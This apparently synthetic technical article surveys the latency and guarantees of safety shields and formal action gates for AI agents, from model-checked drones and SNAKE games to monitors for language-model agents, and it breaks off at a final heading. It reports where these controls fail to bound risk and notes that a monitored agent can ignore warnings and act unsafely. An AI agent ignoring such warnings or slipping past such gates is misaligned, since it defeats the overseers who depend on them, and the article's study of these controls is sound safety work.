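# The run-time cost of proof search and safety shields for agent actions

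## What it takes to check an action before it runs

An action gate is a component that allows, blocks or replaces each action an AI agent proposes, before the action takes effect. The agent may be the flight controller of a drone, the planner of a self-driving car, or a language model that sends commands to other software. Engineers can build a gate from hand-written rules, a second AI model that judges the first, or formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving what a system can and cannot do. A formal gate gives a guarantee for every situation its mathematical description covers, including situations nobody thought to test. It also delays each action until the check finishes. The length of the delay depends on the method, the size of the problem, and how much of the work engineers did offline (before the agent runs) rather than online (while it runs).

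*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives this kind of guarantee a general form. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its environment, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can be a full proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing time grows. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and be conservative where feasible. If it leaves out wind, a proof that a drone never hits a building gives little assurance on a windy day. The proposal concerns whole AI systems, but a gate applies the same components to one action at a time, so its verifier has to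 be fast as well as correct.

### One action through the gate

A shield is an action gate that engineers derive from a world model and a formal specification. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a six-by-six grid. A southwest wind can push the drone off course, and the specification forbids crashing into the buildings that occupy some of the cells. The world model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action in a state leads to possible next states with given probabilities. For instance, a move north from cell 4A ends in 4B with probability p and in 5B, which is one column further east and holds a building, with probability 1 − p.

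Suppose the drone proposes a move that may carry it into 4A. The gate first reads the state, which here is the drone's position. It can ignore the temperature and the delivery address because they don't affect collisions, and leaving such features out of the model means the check takes much less computation. Next the gate encodes the question by combining the state, the proposed action, the world model and the specification into one problem that a verifier can process. In this case the problem is whether the wind could force the drone into a building at any later time if the move goes ahead.

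The verifier then decides whether the proposed move is safe. In a simplified version of the example, where the drone can fly only north or east, moving to cell 4A is unsafe because both moves out of it let the wind carry the drone into 5B, where it would crash. A check of the next position alone would miss this, because 4A itself is empty air. Finally, the gate lets a safe action through and blocks an unsafe one or replaces it, often with a fallback action that engineers already know to be safe, such as braking.

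The verifier can find cells like 4A by working backwards. It starts with the set of crash states and adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, repeating this until there are no more states to add. All remaining states are safe, and so is any action that keeps the agent among them. Könighofer and colleagues note that this takes time proportional to the size of the model. One run classifies every state, so the gate need not repeat the computation for each action.

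In many settings, no action can be given an absolute guarantee of this kind. A drone, for example, might collide with an erratically flown aircraft whatever it does. A probabilistic shield therefore allows an action if the probability of a violation stays below a threshold, usually within some horizon. The horizon is the number of future steps, or the length of time, that the check covers. Over an unlimited future, the threshold would be of little use, because an event with a tiny but constant chance at each step eventually happens with probability one.

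### Offering safe actions, or correcting an unsafe one

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues find the pre-shield easy to combine with several algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, because those algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with almost any agent but can disturb the learning. When the shield replaces an action, the designers have to credit the reward to the action that ran, or the agent will wrongly attribute it to the action it proposed.

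In principle, a pre-shield can be converted into a post-shield and vice versa. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's choice, and returns the choice that will run. The matching pre-shield offers exactly those choices that the function leaves unchanged. To turn a pre-shield into a post-shield, one only needs to add a rule for replacing choices that are not on its list. The amount of computation can differ a good deal, though. If the verifier checks one action at a time and the agent has twenty actions, a pre-shield needs twenty checks where a post-shield needs one. However, a pre-shield can start as soon as the state arrives, and if its list only filters the agent's final ranking, it can run while the agent computes that ranking. A post-shield cannot start until the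 agent has finished.

Permissiveness measures how many of the safe actions a gate lets through. It matters because a gate that blocks nearly everything is safe but useless. Classical shields, which guarantee safety absolutely, never interfere with an agent that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield for probabilistic safety can both guarantee safety and leave every safe agent alone. In their counterexample, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability, each state offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the specification allows a probability of disaster of at most 0.5. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the states meets the specification, while an agent that would take it in both is certain to crash. When an agent reaches the first state and chooses the fatal action, the shield has no information about what the agent would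 have done in the second, so it must either block an acceptable agent or let an unacceptable one through.

A δ-shield makes a simple local check, blocking an action if it raises the risk in the current state by more than a set factor. According to Heck and colleagues, this check does not bound the overall probability of disaster. Two probabilistic shields with the same delay per action may therefore provide very different safety guarantees.

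### How the verifier decides

A model checker explores the states that a model can reach and determines whether a requirement holds, or with what probability. If the drone can make all four compass moves, each with two possible outcomes in the wind, then ten steps allow 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, sequences of moves and gusts. A model checker doesn't have to trace each one, because it can merge all sequences that reach the same cell at the same step. That leaves 36 cells × 4 moves × 10 steps, or 1,440 small calculations. Könighofer and colleagues write that, in general, the time is linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

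Computation that takes linear time in the number of states can still take long, because each added variable multiplies that number. One other drone on the grid raises the count from 36 states to 1,296. Five other drones raise it to about 2.2 billion, and adding a battery gauge with ten levels makes it 22 billion. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best shielding methods handle billions of states, and real applications may demand far more.

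An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a logical formula over numbers, strings or other data and decides whether any values make it true. It needs no list of states, so it suits continuous quantities such as speed and distance. The formula usually describes the disaster to be prevented. For a car, it might state that the braking force lies between two limits and that, at some moment in the next three seconds, the car's front bumper passes the rear bumper of the car ahead. If the solver finds values that fit, they describe a specific crash, and the gate blocks the action. If the solver proves that no such values exist, no crash can happen within three seconds in the world model. A solver can also run out of time without an answer, and the gate must then block the action to keep its guarantee.

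A proof checker confirms that each step of a finished proof follows from the assumptions and earlier steps under fixed rules, without searching for the proof itself. Mathematicians and AI companies use one such checker, Lean, to verify new theorems. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to Anthropic's notes on one of its Lean proofs, the software checks the statement in the formal file but cannot establish that this statement captures everything the paper claims. Likewise, a gate can let through actions it should block if its specification is wrong, even when the proof is valid.

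### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding a proof usually takes more computation than checking it, because the checker follows one line of reasoning while the search has to try many that lead nowhere. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example from route planning. On March 18, 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could check that length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter trip exists took researchers until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. The same imbalance applies to a gate, because one crash is enough to show that an action is unsafe, but the verifier has to rule out every crash to show that it is safe.

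In complexity theory, the class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The class NP contains those whose yes answers have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability, the problem at the core of an SMT solver, is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. A formula with n yes-or-no variables has 2^n possible assignments. Satisfiability remains NP-complete even in 3-SAT, where the formula is a list of conditions on at most three variables each.

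In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), whose exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. P versus NP remains open, and the result does not by itself make today's solvers faster. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that even an improved version overtakes the best earlier methods for general 3-SAT only beyond about 2^8,600,000,000 variables.

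Worst-case theory is a poor guide to typical running times. According to the lecture notes from MIT's *Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (2018), solvers often handle satisfiability very efficiently in practice but still have difficulty with some practical instances. A gate may therefore finish thousands of checks almost instantly, then take much longer on one that looks much like the others.

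Statements about real numbers can be even harder to check. Many safety requirements contain phrases such as "for every disturbance" or "there exists a response", and quantifier elimination rewrites such a statement as an equivalent one without them. For example, if a car at speed v brakes at a constant rate b with an obstacle at distance d, the statement "at every moment until the car stops, it has covered at most the distance d" reduces to v² ≤ 2bd. For arbitrary statements, the time this procedure takes can grow in the worst case like 2^(2^n), where n is the number of variables. This doubly exponential expression is 16 for two variables, 65,536 for four and about 18 billion billion for six.

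The elimination is impractical inside a control loop, but its result is easy to evaluate. Checking v² ≤ 2bd takes three multiplications and a comparison. Such a formula, or a small program that evaluates observed values without search, is called a monitor. Engineers can do the hard reasoning offline and run only the monitor online. A certificate template is a proof or safety function whose parameters, such as the braking rate b, stay open until someone fills them in for a particular car or situation. A proof cache stores checked proofs or verdicts and reuses them while their assumptions still hold, which avoids repeated searches.

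### The delay per action

The time a gate adds to an action has two main parts:

delay per action = encoding time + decision time

Checking an action involves preparing a formula, which includes reading the state, and then solving it. Published timings do not always include both steps. Suppose a gate spends 40 ms preparing the formula and 10 ms solving it. A paper that times only the solver would report 10 ms for a 50 ms delay, and doubling the solver's speed would cut the total by only a tenth. Timings also depend on the processor, and a drone's onboard computer may be many times slower than the workstation used for the measurements.

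Whether 50 ms is a lot depends on the agent. The useful quantity is the gate's share of the whole step:

share = gate time ÷ (gate time + the agent's own thinking time)

Take a controller that runs at 100 Hz, so that it has to issue a command every 10 ms, and suppose its neural network needs 2 ms to choose one. A 50 ms check makes up 50/52, or 96 percent, of the step. Worse, the answer arrives five commands late. A car at 30 meters per second has moved 1.5 meters in the meantime, and the state that the gate checked no longer exists. Now put the same check in front of a language-model agent that thinks for 5 seconds before each command. Its share is 50/5,050, or about 1 percent. Over 200 commands the gate adds 10 seconds to a job of nearly 17 minutes. The controller needs a different kind of gate, while the agent's designers would gain almost nothing from a faster one. (All these numbers are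 invented.)

Real checks rarely take the same time on every run, unlike the 50 ms check used so far. In another invented example, 980 of 1,000 checks take 2 ms, 19 take 30 ms and one takes 400 ms. The mean is 2.9 ms, well within the controller's 10 ms deadline, but the p99, the delay that 99 percent of checks do not exceed, is 30 ms. Engineers call this slow end of the distribution tail latency. At 100 Hz the controller runs 1,000 checks in ten seconds, and 20 of them take longer than 10 ms, so the gate misses its deadline twice a second on average.

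For the language-model agent, the mean is a fair summary, and even the 400 ms check is too short to notice. For a hard deadline, one that the system must never miss, engineers need the worst case. Because a later run may contain a slower check than any seen in testing, they have to prove a bound on the running time for every input the gate can receive, or enforce one by stopping the check after, say, 8 ms and switching to the fallback action. The cutoff preserves the guarantee only if the fallback is safe from whatever state the agent is in at that moment, which someone has to establish beforehand. The cutoff also makes the gate less permissive, because it blocks safe actions whose checks are too slow. With the delays above, it would make the car brake about twice a second.

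## Model checking before every decision: the SNAKE experiments

A slow check delays an agent less if it starts before the agent needs the answer. A service robot that has just entered a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the far end, so its computer can use that time to work out which routes from there will be safe. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) used this idea in a shield that runs a model checker before every decision. They tested it on a two-player version of the game SNAKE. Each snake moves through a maze of corridors and has to eat five apples of its own color before the other snake finishes, and a snake that crashes loses. A learning agent steered one of the snakes and had a choice only where corridors cross.

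### A small model for the next crossing

When the agent's snake enters a corridor, the program builds a small MDP that starts from the current positions of both snakes. The agent has no choices to make until the next crossing, but the opponent may reach crossings before then. The MDP includes every choice the opponent could make there, with probabilities from a given model of its behavior. After the agent's crossing, the MDP continues for a set number of steps, called the horizon, during which both snakes have choices. Each state also records how many turns have passed, so no sequence of moves leads back to an earlier state. The program can therefore compute the probabilities quickly, in one pass from the last step back to the first.

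The program then runs Storm, a probabilistic model checker, on this MDP. For each corridor t that leads out of the crossing, Storm computes val(t), the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the horizon if the snake takes t. This value assumes that the snake makes the safest choice at every later crossing, so it can understate the risk if the shield allows other choices.

The shield keeps corridor t if

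δ · val(t) ≤ optval

where optval is the smallest of the values at that crossing and δ is a number between 0 and 1. The rule comes from Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Suppose the collision probabilities are 0.02 for turning left, 0.03 for going straight on and 0.10 for turning right, and δ is 0.5. Half of 0.03 is 0.015, which is below 0.02, so the shield keeps the way straight on. Half of 0.10 is 0.05, so it blocks the right turn. In effect, a δ of 0.5 permits up to twice the smallest available risk. With δ = 1 only the safest corridors remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

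Because the limit is relative, the shield always allows the safest corridor, so the agent never gets stuck. But it also allows very dangerous moves at a very dangerous crossing. If the three corridors' crash probabilities are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, a δ of 0.5 still lets the snake take the corridor with an even chance of a crash. A shield of this kind can therefore fail to keep a whole run within a fixed safety bound. Conversely, if one corridor carries no risk, any δ above zero blocks every corridor that carries even a tiny risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe an alternative shield that uses a fixed limit and falls back to the safest corridor when none meets it.

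### Seconds per decision

The team timed 200 shield computations for each setting, with horizons from 10 to 29 steps and snakes of length 10 and 15. They used a computer with a 2.4 GHz Intel Core i7-4700MQ laptop processor and 16 GB of memory. The times include both building the MDPs and computing the safety values.

| Horizon (steps) | Mean time | Slowest of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 17 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
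| 20 | under 1 s | about 3 s |
| close to 30 | over 10 s | minutes |

The right-hand column shows the slowest check observed, which is not an upper bound on how long a check can take. If one check in 1,000 were far slower than the rest, a sample of 200 would include no slow checks about 82 percent of the time.

The time grows exponentially with the horizon. If the slowest check took about one second at 17 steps, then three more steps tripled it, which is an increase of about 44 percent per step. Nine further steps at that rate would give 81 seconds at a horizon of 29, in line with the measured minutes. The cause is the number of crossings within reach. Say each snake meets a crossing every five steps and has three ways on. Within 10 steps each has 9 possible routes, which makes 81 combinations for the pair. Within 20 steps there are 6,561 combinations, and within 30 there are 531,441. (The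 layout is invented, and the real program saves some work by merging routes that end in the same state.)

Snake length, by contrast, had little effect on computation time. The team's upper bound on the number of states is proportional to h · l^a · l^b, where h is the horizon, l the snake length, and a and b the numbers of decision points that the two snakes can reach within the horizon. With three decision points each, going from length 10 to length 15 could multiply the states by 1.5^6, or about 11. The measured times hardly changed because the MDP starts from the snakes' current position. An offline shield would have to cover all the ways a longer tail can lie in the maze, while an online shield only has to handle the current one. This is the main advantage of online shielding, and it makes computation time depend on how many futures lie within the horizon, and much less on the size of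 the whole game.

### Hiding the delay, and what happens when it shows

A check delays the agent only if it takes longer than the current task. A three-second check causes no delay if the snake needs four seconds to cross a corridor, but if it needs only two, it reaches the crossing one second before the check finishes. Könighofer and colleagues assumed that each task takes at least one second, which by their measurements is long enough to check a horizon of 17.

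The drawback of starting early is that the opponent may not have decided yet, so the probabilities have to average over everything it could do. The program can therefore update the shield when the opponent makes a choice, if enough time remains. An update takes little computation because the transition probabilities stay the same, so the program only has to change the starting state and can reuse values it has already computed. A corridor with a collision probability of zero needs no update, because it is safe whatever the opponent does.

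In the journal version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) state that they give no worst-case computation time. Because an agent can reach a decision before the shield is ready, they restrict the method to settings where the agent can do something else, such as wait. They recommend it where the average time between decisions exceeds the average analysis time, but this doesn't rule out late answers. At a horizon of 20, an agent with two seconds between decisions would meet the recommendation and still sometimes have to wait. Waiting also needs its own safety argument. Both snakes in the SNAKE model move on every turn, so the computed probabilities don't cover a snake that pauses, and a robot waiting in a narrow corridor may be in another robot's way.

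This approach helps little when an agent decides at every step, because the agent has almost no idle time in which to run the check, and every step of the horizon adds branches to the model. A shorter horizon reduces the checking time, but the snake may then enter a corridor that is safe for the next few steps and find only bad options at the end. The team advises choosing a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighboring decision points.

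### The comparison with a six-hour shield

Könighofer and colleagues compare their timings with those of an offline shield that Jansen and colleagues built for the arcade game PAC-MAN. Computing that shield with a horizon of 10 took about six hours on a standard notebook, even though Jansen and colleagues had already made the problem much smaller. Their safety model leaves out everything that affects only the score, such as which rewards the player has collected. A map with n rewards has 2^n combinations of collected and uncollected ones, so tracking 34 rewards would multiply the number of states by about 17 billion. Leaving the rewards out made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller.

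The six-hour and one-second figures measure different things. The six hours covered every decision on the map, and after that the game only has to look up stored values. The one second covered a single decision, and the check has to be repeated at the next crossing. At a full second per check, the online method would reach six hours of computing after 21,600 decisions. The games also had different opponents. PAC-MAN had four, although the offline computation handled one at a time and the program combined the results during play. SNAKE had a single opponent with a long body.

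The online method has a better argument at long horizons. Near 30 steps, each decision took more than ten seconds on average. An offline shield would have to repeat that computation for every decision state, and could cover at most 8,640 states in a day. Könighofer and colleagues estimate that the whole job would take days and produce a large database. But an online check of that length could finish in time in a factory where each robot task lasts minutes.

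### Why the shield has to stay on

With a horizon of 15 steps and only the safest corridors allowed, the shielded agent never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place. An agent trained and run without a shield won 54. Part of this gap exists because the unshielded agent was a weak baseline. The agent's only input was the distance to the next apple, so without the shield it had no information about the other snake.

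In the 2022 experiments, the agent was a neural network that received the map, the apples and the positions of both snakes. On one of the maps, Könighofer and colleagues rewarded it for risky attempts to cut off the opponent, then had each trained version play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. An agent trained without a shield won 870 games without it and 913 with it. An agent trained with a shield won 906 games with it but only 698 without, because it had never experienced the collisions that the shield prevented. Penalizing the agent for each blocked action during training raised its wins without the shield to at most 776. The team concluded that the shield needs to run in operation as well as in training. Its computation therefore has to be repeated at every decision for as long as the agent is in use.

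### Learning the world model during training

These shields depend on a world model that someone supplies in advance. Waga, Castellano and colleagues removed that requirement in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) by learning the model while the agent trains. Their program stores the agent's experience as a tree of actions and outcomes, and merges branches that seem to lead to the same situation. Merging lets the shield block some actions that the agent has never tried, if similar ones have ended badly. The program regularly rebuilds the shield from the latest model by solving a non-probabilistic game between the agent and its environment.

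The team ran each experiment 30 times on a server with an AMD EPYC 7702P processor, using eight CPUs and one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card per run. The table gives the mean total times, which include regular test phases. The last column shows the extra time divided by the number of training steps.

| Benchmark | Training steps | Without shield | With dynamic shield | Extra per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
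| Taxi | 200,000 | 336 s | 612 s | 1.4 ms |
| Cliff walk | 200,000 | 355 s | 839 s | 2.4 ms |
| Water tank | 500,000 | 1,860 s | 6,081 s | 8.4 ms |
| Car racing | 200,000 | 7,650 s | 12,532 s | 24 ms |
| Grid world | 100,000 | 177 s | 4,549 s | 44 ms |
| Self-driving car | 200,000 | 866 s | 10,087 s | 46 ms |
| Sidewalk | 100,000 | 763 s | 6,396 s | 56 ms |

The largest total overhead was about two and a half hours, for the self-driving car. Waga and colleagues consider this acceptable for training that can run overnight. The per-step figures are averages over whole runs, so they are a poor guide to how long rebuilding the shield delayed any single action.

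In exchange, the shield cut the number of car-racing episodes in which the car spun off the road by about 77 percent. In the grid world, it cut bad episodes only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the finished controller was slightly less safe than one trained without the shield. The guarantee is also weaker than that of a shield with a correct model, because safety holds only in the limit, once the agent has explored enough for the learned model to be right. To allow that exploration, the shield treats untried actions as safe unless the learned model suggests otherwise, so the agent has to make some mistakes first.

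### Model checking beside a language-model agent

Nobody has an exact world model for a language-model agent that edits code or sends email, so recent systems learn one from logs. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) records each tool call as a transition between states such as "collecting information" and "trying to fix the bug". A background thread updates an MDP with the observed frequencies and periodically runs Storm to compute, for example, the highest probability that the agent will succeed. Since the thread runs beside the agent, no action has to wait for it, but an alert may come after the action it concerns, so AgentGuard is not strictly an action gate. Koohestani gives no timings and warns that repeatedly checking the entire model could add substantial overhead for complex agents.

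In AgentGuard, developers have to define the states by hand. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) learns them from logs with a decision tree. The tree sorts snapshots of the agent by simple questions, such as whether it has written any files yet, and the learning procedure picks the questions that best predict the next tool call. The prototype treats transitions that never occurred in the logs as impossible and passes the resulting MDP to Storm. This suits detecting unusual behavior, one of the system's purposes, but it would be a poor default for a safety gate, because a kind of failure absent from the logs would get a probability of zero.

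Some uncertainty about an agent's actions comes from unreliable detectors rather than from its future behavior. For instance, a policy may forbid sending personal data outside a company, but the detector for personal data sometimes fails. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) write such policies in Datalog, a language of logical rules and facts, and compute an upper bound on the probability of a violation without assuming that errors are independent. A sound bound has to allow for detectors that fail on the same documents. If two detectors each miss 5 percent of cases, independent errors would let 0.25 percent past both, but errors on the same documents would let 5 percent past.

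### From 430 milliseconds to a stored answer

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Pro2Guard*, reports timings. Its method learns a Markov chain before deployment. A Markov chain is an MDP without choices, and here the transition probabilities already reflect the agent's habits. In the paper's household robot example, the stove went on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions from the state "in the kitchen, stove off", a probability of about 17 percent. At run time, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and the system intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

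Without intervention, a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6 percent of cases and completed 59.4 percent of its tasks. Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 cut unsafe behavior to 2.6 percent, but also cut task completion to 10.4 percent. A milder intervention, which adds a warning to the agent's prompt and lets it reconsider, resulted in 14.1 percent unsafe behavior and 47.7 percent completion. The agent can still ignore the warning and proceed.

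The probabilities are estimates. Wang and colleagues calculate that certifying one to within 0.1 of the true value with 95 percent confidence would take at least 185 recorded runs with their least demanding method and up to about 100,000 with the strictest. They used 30 per task, and present the results as evidence that the monitor is useful, not as a certified guarantee.

For the household agent, PRISM took 430 ms per decision on average, while reading and encoding the state took less than 1 ms. If a language model ran for five seconds per step, PRISM would take up about 8 percent of the total time. In the driving simulator Apollo, the same approach took 101 ms on average (standard deviation 17 ms), slightly longer than the 100 ms control cycle. Wang and colleagues suggest running the monitor only once every ten cycles. They don't name the processor for either measurement.

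Because the Markov chain stays fixed during execution, the household system can compute the answer for every state once and store it. This cut the overhead to between 5 and 8 ms for the smallest models, 13 ms for 8 states, 28 ms for 16 and less than 50 ms for 32. Wang and colleagues describe the lookup as taking constant time, so some other part of the overhead must grow with the model. AgentGuard could not use such a table for long, because each update to its MDP can change the stored probabilities.

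## Shields computed in advance and looked up at run time

If the world model doesn't change while the agent runs, engineers can check every action in every state before deployment and store the results. At run time, the agent's computer looks up the current state to get the list of allowed actions instead of running a search. But the offline computation has to cover states the agent may never visit, and the results have to fit in memory.

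### From bad states to a table of actions

As an example, a car approaches a wall in discrete steps. Its state is its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step, and its distance from the wall in cells. At each step the car can brake by 1, hold its speed or accelerate by 1, and it then moves the number of cells given by its new speed. The bad states are those in which it has passed the wall.

The algorithm first removes every state where even braking takes the car through the wall: speed 3 at distance 0 or 1, and speed 2 at distance 0. In the next round it removes speed 3 at distance 2, because braking there leads to speed 2 at distance 0, which has already been removed. After that there are no more states to remove. For each remaining state, the program stores the actions that lead to another remaining state. At speed 2 and distance 3, the car may brake or hold its speed, but not accelerate, because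 that would bring it to the wall at speed 3.

If an action has several possible outcomes, the table includes it only when every outcome is a remaining state. If the world model is wrong and the agent ends up in a removed state, the table has no entry for that state. Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback action for this case.

A probabilistic shield stores the risk of every action in every state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes these risks, compares each with a threshold such as 0.01, and gives the learning agent a list of yes-or-no values at each step.

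### Grids for continuous systems

Real speeds and distances vary continuously, so no table can list every state. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) divides the state space into a grid of equal cells and treats each cell as one state. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. The paper's main example is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to hit the ball. A hit works only when the ball is at least four meters up.

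The safe cells are the largest set S in which every cell C meets two conditions:

1. C contains no bad state.
2. Some action leads from C only to cells in S, whichever state in C the system started from.

The second condition is hard to check because each cell contains infinitely many states. An exact decision procedure exists for the ball but may take doubly exponential time, and the question is undecidable for systems with more complicated motion. Brorholt and colleagues therefore simulate evenly spaced starting points in each cell and record where they end up. The table gives the time to compute a shield with four points per dimension, on an AMD Ryzen 7 5700X processor with 33 GiB of memory.

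| System | Grid cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 900,000 | 2 min 14 s |
| Bouncing ball | 3.6 million | 19 min |
| Voltage converter | 1.7 million | 18 min |
| Voltage converter | 7.0 million | 1 h 19 min |
| Cruise control | 1.5 million | 36 min |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 5 h 23 min |

The oil pump took longest, despite having one of the smaller grids, because its state has the most dimensions. With four points per dimension, each pair of cell and action needs 16 simulations in two dimensions and 256 in four.

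Sampling can miss a dangerous outcome, so these shields are not guaranteed to be safe. The team found an unsafe run of the bouncing ball when it sampled only two points per dimension on the coarser grid. When it sampled four, an agent acting at random produced no violations in a million episodes, so the probability of a safe episode is above 99.999 percent, with 99 percent confidence. To build a shield that is safe by construction, the team used JuliaReach, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state. This took 41 hours on the finer grid, compared with 19 minutes by sampling. Larger time steps cut the 41 hours to 24.5, but the result was so conservative that it classified the starting state as unsafe.

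Coarse grids cause the same problem. A large cell may contain one state that leads to disaster, and the algorithm then has to remove the whole cell, which can make its neighbors unsafe. For cruise control, a grid of 190,000 cells left no safe action at the start. Engineers therefore need small cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 intervals per dimension and one byte per cell, enough for yes-or-no entries on eight actions, a two-dimensional grid takes 10 kB, a four-dimensional grid 100 MB and a six-dimensional grid 1 TB.

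Computing time runs out even sooner. At the speed of the 19-minute run, which handled about 3,200 cells per second with 16 simulations per action, a four-dimensional grid of this kind would take about six days. A six-dimensional one would take some 2,600 years. (This assumes the same time per simulation and four points per dimension throughout.)

### Thousands of lookups per second

Heck and colleagues measured the run-time overhead of a precomputed shield. Their four test models were a slippery corridor with 15 states, a power-management problem with 797, and two drone-delivery tasks with 1,859 and about 87,000. Their program is written in Python and uses Storm for model checking. Each run had one core of an AMD EPYC 9124 processor and 16 GB of memory. The offline step, which computes the lowest achievable probability of disaster from each state, took under a second for every model.

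The classical shield allows only actions that keep this probability at its minimum. It answered 2,700 queries per second on the smallest model (0.37 ms each) and 2,200 on the largest (0.46 ms each). The largest model has almost 6,000 times as many states, but each query took about a quarter longer. These times are averages that include the simulator's work and start-up, so the shield's share is smaller. They don't measure tail latency.

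The classical shield can be far too strict when the specification tolerates some risk. Heck and colleagues proved that, for any limit strictly between zero and one, no shield can both keep the probability of disaster below the limit and never interfere with a safe agent. The proof needs a model with only five states. In practice, a shield's designer therefore has to choose how to treat the paths the agent did not take.

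An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on those paths. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken:

extra risk = sum over all steps of (probability of reaching this step) × (risk after the agent's choice − lowest possible risk)

The shield intervenes when the total would exceed the limit minus the lowest possible risk at the start. In the earlier example, chance sends the agent to one of two states, each with a harmless and a fatal action, and the limit is 0.5. The agent reaches the first state with probability 0.5, and the fatal action there raises the risk from 0 to 1, so it adds 0.5 to the total and the shield allows it. The shield also allows the fatal action in the second state by the same calculation, so an agent that would take it in both states is certain to crash. A pessimistic shield is safe because it assumes the worst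 about the path not taken, but as a result it blocks the fatal action in both states.

To do better, the shield has to divide the permitted risk among the paths in advance. Heck and colleagues build such a shield from a log of the agent's past choices. They start with the classical shield and consider the logged choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it. They add a choice only if the worst agent the enlarged shield would allow still respects the limit. In the example, the resulting shield allows the first fatal action in the log and blocks the other. As the log grows, the shield approaches the point where allowing anything more would make it unsafe.

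This shield needs more computation per query. Its decision depends on the history, because an action may be acceptable after a cautious start but not after a risky one. It also has to handle agents that choose at random, for example by turning left 70 percent of the time. If the shield allows two such mixtures after the same history, it can also allow any blend of the two. The shield therefore solves a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints, at every query to check whether the proposed mixture is a blend of allowed ones.

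The next table compares the shields on the 87,000-state drone model. The agent is greedy and ignores safety. The limit on crashes is 20 percent, and the crash probabilities cover the first 50 steps. The δ-shield in this test blocks actions that add more than a fixed amount of risk.

| Shield | Guarantees the limit | Crash probability | Choices allowed | Queries per second | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
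| None | no | 91.2% | 100% | – | – |
| Classical | yes | 0% | 16.0% | 2,200 | 11 MB |
| Additive δ-shield | no | 13.9% | 91.5% | 2,200 | 14 MB |
| Optimistic | no | 58.6% | 96.7% | 1,500 | 10 MB |
| Pessimistic | yes | 0% | 16.0% | 1,700 | 10 MB |
| Built from a log | yes | 20.0% | 74.3% | 1,800 | 126 MB |
| Updated while running | yes | 19.7% | 73.3% | 900 | 99 MB |

The δ-shield stayed under the limit here by luck, though its few crashes and few blocked choices make it look best. On the power-management model, with the same limit and a greedy agent, it blocked almost nothing, and the probability of failure was 47.9 percent. The shield built from a log allowed more than four times as many choices as the classical shield and kept its guarantee, but each query took about 0.1 ms longer.

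The shield in the last row needs no log in advance. It starts out as the classical shield, blocks any risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and decides after the episode whether to allow it from then on. The update has to wait until the episode ends because a shield that updated during an episode would allow the fatal action in whichever of the two states the agent had reached, and the agent would always crash.

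Across the four models, this shield answered between 700 and 1,800 queries per second, counting the time spent on updates. Longer episodes slow it down because the histories grow. On the smaller drone model, the rate fell from 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes, which is still less than 4 ms per query on average. But the updates run between episodes, so the delay before a typical action may be shorter than this average and the pause after an episode may be longer.

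Memory depends more on the stored histories than on the size of the model. The self-updating shield used 432 MB for the drone model with 1,859 states and 99 MB for the one with 87,000. A variant that ignores history cut the memory for the power-management model from 391 MB to 27 MB and was about as permissive there. On the large drone model, however, it was no more permissive than the classical shield.

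### Do large tables cause delays?

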